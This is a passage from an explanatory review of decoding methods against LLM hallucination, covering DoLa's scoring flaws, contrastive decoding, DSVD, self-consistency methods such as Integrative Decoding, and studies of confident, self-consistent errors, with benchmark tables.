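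The length bias follows from the same equation. Without the softmax, log V stays in the score and adds 11.76 for every token of an answer, much like the constant in Da Silva and colleagues' experiment. An early layer with no information can therefore produce a large apparent gain on a multiple-choice test without changing what the model writes.

DoLa's selection rule makes this more likely because it picks the layer that differs most from the last one, which tends to be the layer where the model has done the least computation. The rule is meant to adapt to each token, but Yu and colleagues found that it nearly always selected the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when the candidates were the upper half and layer 0 when they were the lower half. Sakai and colleagues likewise found that it selected layer 16 in over 80% of cases on Llama 7B.

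### Free answers on newer models

Da Silva and colleagues did not retest open-ended answers, because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 model that rated them. The scoring fault can't have inflated those results, since applying the softmax doesn't change which token scores highest. The original gain of 12 to 17 points on these answers therefore needs a separate check.

Yu and colleagues tested DoLa on the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B, using a different rating model. DoLa again raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, from 37.3% to 52.6%. The share of informative answers rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, but the share of truthful ones fell from 88.9% to 79.1%, so false answers nearly doubled, from 11% to 21%. DoLa mostly made the model answer more often, as it did with Llama 33B.

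The contrast is an unlikely cause if the early layer's next-token distribution is almost uniform. The repetition penalty that DoLa normally includes is a more likely one. It lowers the scores of tokens already in the text to prevent loops. The TruthfulQA prompt instructs the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, so if the penalty also covers the prompt, it makes that reply less likely.

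Tests without such an instruction show little change. On the trivia questions, the same Llama model answered 67.3% correctly with DoLa and 67.0% without. *DSVD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the factual precision (FActScore) of biographies written by three chatbots. DoLa changed the score by +0.1 points on Llama 2 7B, +0.5 on Llama 3 8B and −0.7 on Qwen 2.5 7B. DoLa also slowed generation more than Chuang and colleagues had reported, adding 11% to 19% to the time per token on three Llama 3 models.

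### Removing the contrast in image models

DoLa is a form of contrastive decoding, which compares a model's predictions with those of a weaker version. Researchers have also applied the idea to image-describing models, which often mention objects that aren't there. One method, VCD, contrasts the predictions for an image with those for a noisy copy. Another, SID, weakens the model by keeping only the least informative parts of the image.

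Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the contrast is responsible for the gains. With ordinary sampling, 57.4% of captions from the image model LLaVA 1.5 7B mentioned an absent object. VCD lowered this to 57.2% and SID to 51.8%. The probability cutoff without the contrast gave 53.4%, and plain greedy decoding gave 50.0%, lower than with either method. When they replaced the contrast with random noise of a similar size, the rate was 51.4% for VCD and 51.5% for SID, so both did at least as well as the originals.

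They did not test DoLa. Their explanation for the captions, that the cutoff makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding, doesn't apply to TruthfulQA answers that a model already writes by greedy decoding. Their yes/no test is a closer parallel. When they asked LLaVA whether an object was in an image, adding the same number to the model's preference for "yes" on every question raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than any of the three contrastive methods did. As in DoLa's multiple-choice results, a constant that didn't depend on the question was enough to produce the gain.

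### Successors

Yu and colleagues tried to improve the contrast with PruneCD, which removes the few middle layers whose absence lowers TruthfulQA scores most and runs the remaining layers to the end. The pruned model's predictions have an entropy of 2.27 and share 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model's, so the two can be usefully compared. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers both truthful and informative rose from 37.3% to 79.0%. Much of that gain is probably stylistic, because Yu and colleagues explain that PruneCD often writes "I have no comment" followed by a short reason, which earns full marks for both truth and information. On trivia questions, where this doesn't help, accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 67.5%.

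DSVD, a method from Guo and colleagues, looks for errors after the model has made them instead of contrasting layers. Small networks, trained on the model's own right and wrong answers, monitor its layers as it generates text. If they flag one of the last ten tokens, the system goes back ten tokens, generates five alternative continuations and keeps the one with the best combined score for probability and low risk of error. In one example, the model places Fullers Bridge in New Zealand, and the system goes back and changes this to Australia. On science questions, the networks were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers after the model had answered, scoring 87 against 65 beforehand (50 is chance). FActScore rose by 0.7 points on Llama 2 7B, 1.8 on Llama 3 8B and 2.5 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Monitoring alone adds about 5% to the time per token, and ten corrections in one text bring the total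 increase to about 20%.

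## Self-consistency: comparing several answers to one question

Self-consistency needs only the model's output text, whereas DoLa and DSVD check for errors inside the model. A system asks the same question several times with sampling on and compares the answers. The premise is that facts the model has learned recur across samples, while details it invents vary.

If a model has learned a person's birth year, it assigns most of the probability to that year, so nearly every sample contains it. If it hasn't, it usually spreads the probability over many plausible years, so two samples seldom match.

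### Scoring a claim by its support

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, express the premise as a score. For a claim s and k other samples r₁ to r_k, the support is

f(s) = (1/k) Σ P(consistent | s, r_j)

where P(consistent | s, r_j) is the probability that sample r_j supports the claim, usually as estimated by a language model. Suppose a biography states that a chemist was born in 1921 and studied in Vienna. Four other samples support the year with probabilities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the city with 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The year scores 0.9 and the city 0.3, so Vienna is the claim to doubt. However, a sample that never mentions the chemist's studies gives Vienna little support either, so a true but rarely mentioned detail can score as low as an invented one.

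Self-consistency began in 2022, when Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had models solve short-answer problems several times and took the most common final answer. If a model gets a sum right 40% of the time and its other attempts are spread over many wrong answers, the most common answer will nearly always be right. Voting helps much less with simple facts. When the answer is a single token, the most common answer over many samples is the most probable token, which greedy decoding would have picked anyway.

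SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, extended the comparison to longer texts. It measures how well each sentence agrees with other samples from the same model, as Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra explain in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024). SelfCheckGPT detects doubtful sentences but does not correct them. Unlike DoLa, it works on closed commercial models.

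### Abstaining when the samples disagree

Altinisik and colleagues tested the simplest use of such a check on TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions. The model answers once with greedy decoding, then several times at a temperature of 1.0. It then judges whether each sample names the same person, place or thing as the greedy answer. The system returns the greedy answer if at least half of the samples match it, and otherwise abstains. The table shows results without and with this rule, as percentages of all questions.

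| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 → 58.4 | 14.8 → 2.1 | 65.1 → 56.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 → 74.0 | 22.0 → 11.3 | 55.0 → 62.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.1 → 54.9 | 32.2 → 6.9 | 34.9 → 48.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 55.5 → 14.8 | 40.5 → 1.7 | 15.0 → 13.1 |

The rule removed six in seven of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers, but it also removed 1.7 correct answers for every wrong one. For Gemma 2 9B, it removed only about 0.3 correct answers for every wrong one. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the rule improved Gemma's results overall but made Llama's worse.

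Qwen 2.5 3B withheld nearly three quarters of the answers it had right. Some of the correct answers that models withheld were probably lost because of poor judging rather than real disagreement between answers. Altinisik and colleagues observed that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge reliably whether two answers matched, and they suggest using a more capable model as the judge.

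Agreement was weaker evidence of truth on harder questions. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, the rule raised Gemma 2 9B's precision from 44.2% to 55.9%. About 44% of the answers it still gave were therefore wrong, even though at least half of the samples supported each one.

### Writing a better answer from several samples

For long answers, Universal Self-Consistency (USC) puts all the samples into one prompt and asks the model to pick the one most consistent with the rest. Any false claims in the chosen sample remain. Two studies, by Thirukovalluru and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, also found that models tend to pick whichever sample comes first in the prompt.

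Atomic Self-Consistency, a method by Thirukovalluru and colleagues, selects claims instead of whole answers. It draws 50 samples, splits them into sentences or list items, groups those with the same content and keeps only groups above a minimum size. They tested it with ChatGPT on questions that have long lists of correct answers. A single response had a precision of 21.4% and a recall of 13.8%. Deleting its items that rarely recurred in other samples raised precision to 24.2% but lowered recall to 12.5%. Merging the recurring items from all 50 samples gave a precision of 23.0% and a recall of 20.5%, both higher than for the single response.

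Together, the 50 samples contained 40.1% of the expected answers, so the method left out about half of the correct items that ChatGPT had produced at least once. Many correct items evidently appear too rarely to be distinguished from invented ones.

Integrative Decoding compares the samples while the model is writing. The system first draws k samples. It then runs k copies of the model side by side, each with the question, one of the samples and the question again in its context. At every step, the system adds up the log probabilities from all the copies and picks the token with the highest total:

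next token = argmax over y of Σ log p(y | question, r_j, question, text so far)

Every copy then continues from that same token, so together they write a single answer.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose two of three copies each give Vienna a probability of 0.6 and Prague 0.3, and the third gives Vienna 0.2 and Prague 0.7. The products are 0.072 for Vienna and 0.063 for Prague, so the rule selects Vienna. If the third copy gave Vienna only 0.1, Vienna's product would be 0.036 and the rule would select Prague, even though two of the three copies rated Vienna more likely. Unlike a majority vote, the rule therefore favours tokens that no copy rates as very unlikely.

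A model with a draft in its context tends to repeat the draft's claims. Chain-of-Verification tries to avoid this weakness, but this method uses it, with each copy of the model leaning towards a different sample. If the samples contain different errors, each error gets little support from the other copies, while shared claims get support from all the copies.

### How Integrative Decoding compares

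Cheng and colleagues compared the method with several others on six chatbots of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, the chatbots had to list five achievements of each of 250 computer scientists, and GPT-4 checked every item against Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct items for three of the chatbots. Self-reflection puts all the samples into one prompt, with an instruction to write a new answer from the factual information in them.

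| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 16.2 | 26.6 | 18.6 |
| DoLa | 15.6 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| USC | 16.7 | 27.9 | 18.8 |
| Self-reflection | 16.6 | 34.0 | 19.8 |
| Integrative Decoding | 17.3 | 42.0 | 22.6 |

On Llama 3, Integrative Decoding raised the number of correct items per scientist from 1.28 to 2.00, so it added true content as well as improving precision. More than half of the items were still wrong. The gain on Llama 2 was only about one point, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the method works better on stronger models. DoLa barely changed the results, as in the other tests of free-form answers on newer models.

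On TruthfulQA, Integrative Decoding raised Llama 3's combined score for truth and informativeness from 51.6% to 62.8%. The share of informative answers rose too, from 96.6% to 99.0%, so the model did not become more truthful by avoiding the questions.

In one of their examples, Qwen 2 7B listed the achievements of the software engineer David Parnas. With greedy decoding, three of the five items were false, including the claim that he helped develop a debugging technique called slicing. With Integrative Decoding, all five were correct, but some were vague, such as one about the importance of clear structure in software. A vague claim is compatible with more samples than a specific one, so part of the gain in precision may come from less specific answers.

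Answers to LongFact prompts are detailed descriptions that often exceed a thousand tokens. Recall here is the number of true facts divided by 128, so a recall of 70.7% means roughly 90 true facts. Each cell lists precision, then recall, in percent.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 88.1 / 75.6 | 90.0 / 70.7 | 91.2 / 61.1 |
| DoLa | 88.0 / 75.5 | 90.3 / 70.5 | 91.2 / 61.0 |
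| USC | 86.5 / 72.1 | 89.7 / 71.8 | 90.6 / 61.3 |
| Self-reflection | 86.8 / 58.2 | 89.4 / 46.1 | 91.2 / 63.0 |
| Integrative Decoding | 89.0 / 77.5 | 92.2 / 77.7 | 91.8 / 68.5 |

With self-reflection, Llama 3 gave about 30 fewer true facts per answer, and its precision did not improve. On GLM-4 9B, self-reflection raised precision from 87.2% to 88.7% but lowered recall from 62.7% to 36.8%. Fine-grained self-consistency has the model extract what the samples share and write a new answer from it. On Llama 3, its precision of 92.5% was slightly higher than that of Integrative Decoding, but its answers contained about 39 fewer true facts.

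These methods take a lot of computation. With four samples on Llama 3, Integrative Decoding took 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding. USC took 9 times as long, self-reflection 19 times, and two methods that check claims one by one took 71 and 82 times as long. DoLa adds at most about a fifth to greedy decoding's time. Cheng and colleagues used up to 16 samples, and always 16 on LongFact. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each doubling improved accuracy by about the same amount.

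### Errors that every sample repeats

None of these methods can help when the samples agree on something false. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They define it as a wrong greedy answer whose meaning is repeated in all 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama chatbots with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the total.

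They then tested how well various detectors distinguish wrong answers from right ones. One was semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. A high value suggests the model is guessing. Ten samples with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten samples split into groups of five, three and two give 1.03.

The measure of success was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

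| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy performs so poorly here almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors because their samples agreed. It falls below chance because some correct answers vary a little between samples, which makes them look more suspicious than the errors. The declines in the other rows are more informative, because those detectors don't rely on comparing samples.

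A model can repeat an error even when it has learned the correct answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly and put them in other prompts with equivalent meaning. The model sometimes gave a wrong answer with high certainty. Drawing more samples from the same prompt would be unlikely to expose such an error, but asking in a different way might. This is a reason to prefer verification questions to plain resampling.

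### Confident errors in post-trained models

Post-training appears to make the problem worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues asked five base models and their post-trained versions, all with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, while the post-trained models each made between 560 and 2,061.

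They also followed Tulu 3, a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released the model from each stage of training. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after instruction training, 621 after preference training and 852 after final reinforcement learning. Each stage concentrated more probability on the most likely token, so samples vary less and a consistency check has less variation to detect.

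When Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral 7B's confident errors and 72.3% of Qwen3 8B's recurred identically. Raising the temperature to 1.0 lowered these shares to 44.1% and 49.5%, but only about one sample in nine contained the correct answer. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen, hardly better than chance. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities, which needs no extra samples, had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73.

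The table shows the percentage of confident errors that DoLa and the four other defences tested each removed, and the percentage of confident correct answers that each kept.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B: removed / kept | Mistral 7B: removed / kept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to admit uncertainty | 5.6 / 65.2 | 7.8 / 97.2 |
| Reviewing its own answer | 4.9 / 81.4 | 6.8 / 99.2 |
| Self-consistency | 6.8 / 97.4 | 6.3 / 99.0 |
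| DoLa | 8.3 / 97.1 | 6.2 / 99.5 |
| Abstaining above an entropy threshold | 4.8 / 97.0 | 8.3 / 97.7 |

Self-consistency used ten samples on Llama and five on Mistral. On Llama, only three of the five defences kept at least 97% of correct answers, as required. The real effects may be even smaller than those in the table, because a control run on Mistral with greedy decoding and no defence also removed 3.7% of the errors.

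The published figures are not entirely consistent. In a more detailed breakdown, the 65.2% is listed for Qwen3 8B, and the prompt removed 74.8% of that model's errors instead of 5.6%. In both sets of results, though, neither self-consistency nor DoLa removed more than 8.3% of the errors on any model.

Huang and colleagues also tried 24 settings of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers per model. Among settings that kept at least 97% of the correct answers, the best one corrected four errors and lost no correct answers. One setting that directly subtracted a late layer's scores kept only 1% of Qwen's correct answers.

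These tests are deliberately hard on the defences, because Huang and colleagues selected errors made with high confidence. Their counts imply that such errors make up about 5% to 16% of the five post-trained models' wrong answers. The models were less confident in the rest, and for those, disagreement between samples can still be a useful warning, as it was when Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell by half.

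### A second model as checker

Different models seem to repeat different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap might be larger between models of equal strength, since the Llama model is five times the size and presumably knows more of the answers. Still, the result supports having another model check an answer over drawing more samples from the first.

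They built such a checker by feeding one model's answer to a second model and training a small classifier on the second model's activations. Combining it with a classifier on the first model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. For answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, adding even the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, while a Qwen model of the same size raised it to 0.836.

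Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879, and its activations alone gave 0.874. The model that wrote the answer could therefore be closed, as long as the checker's activations are accessible.
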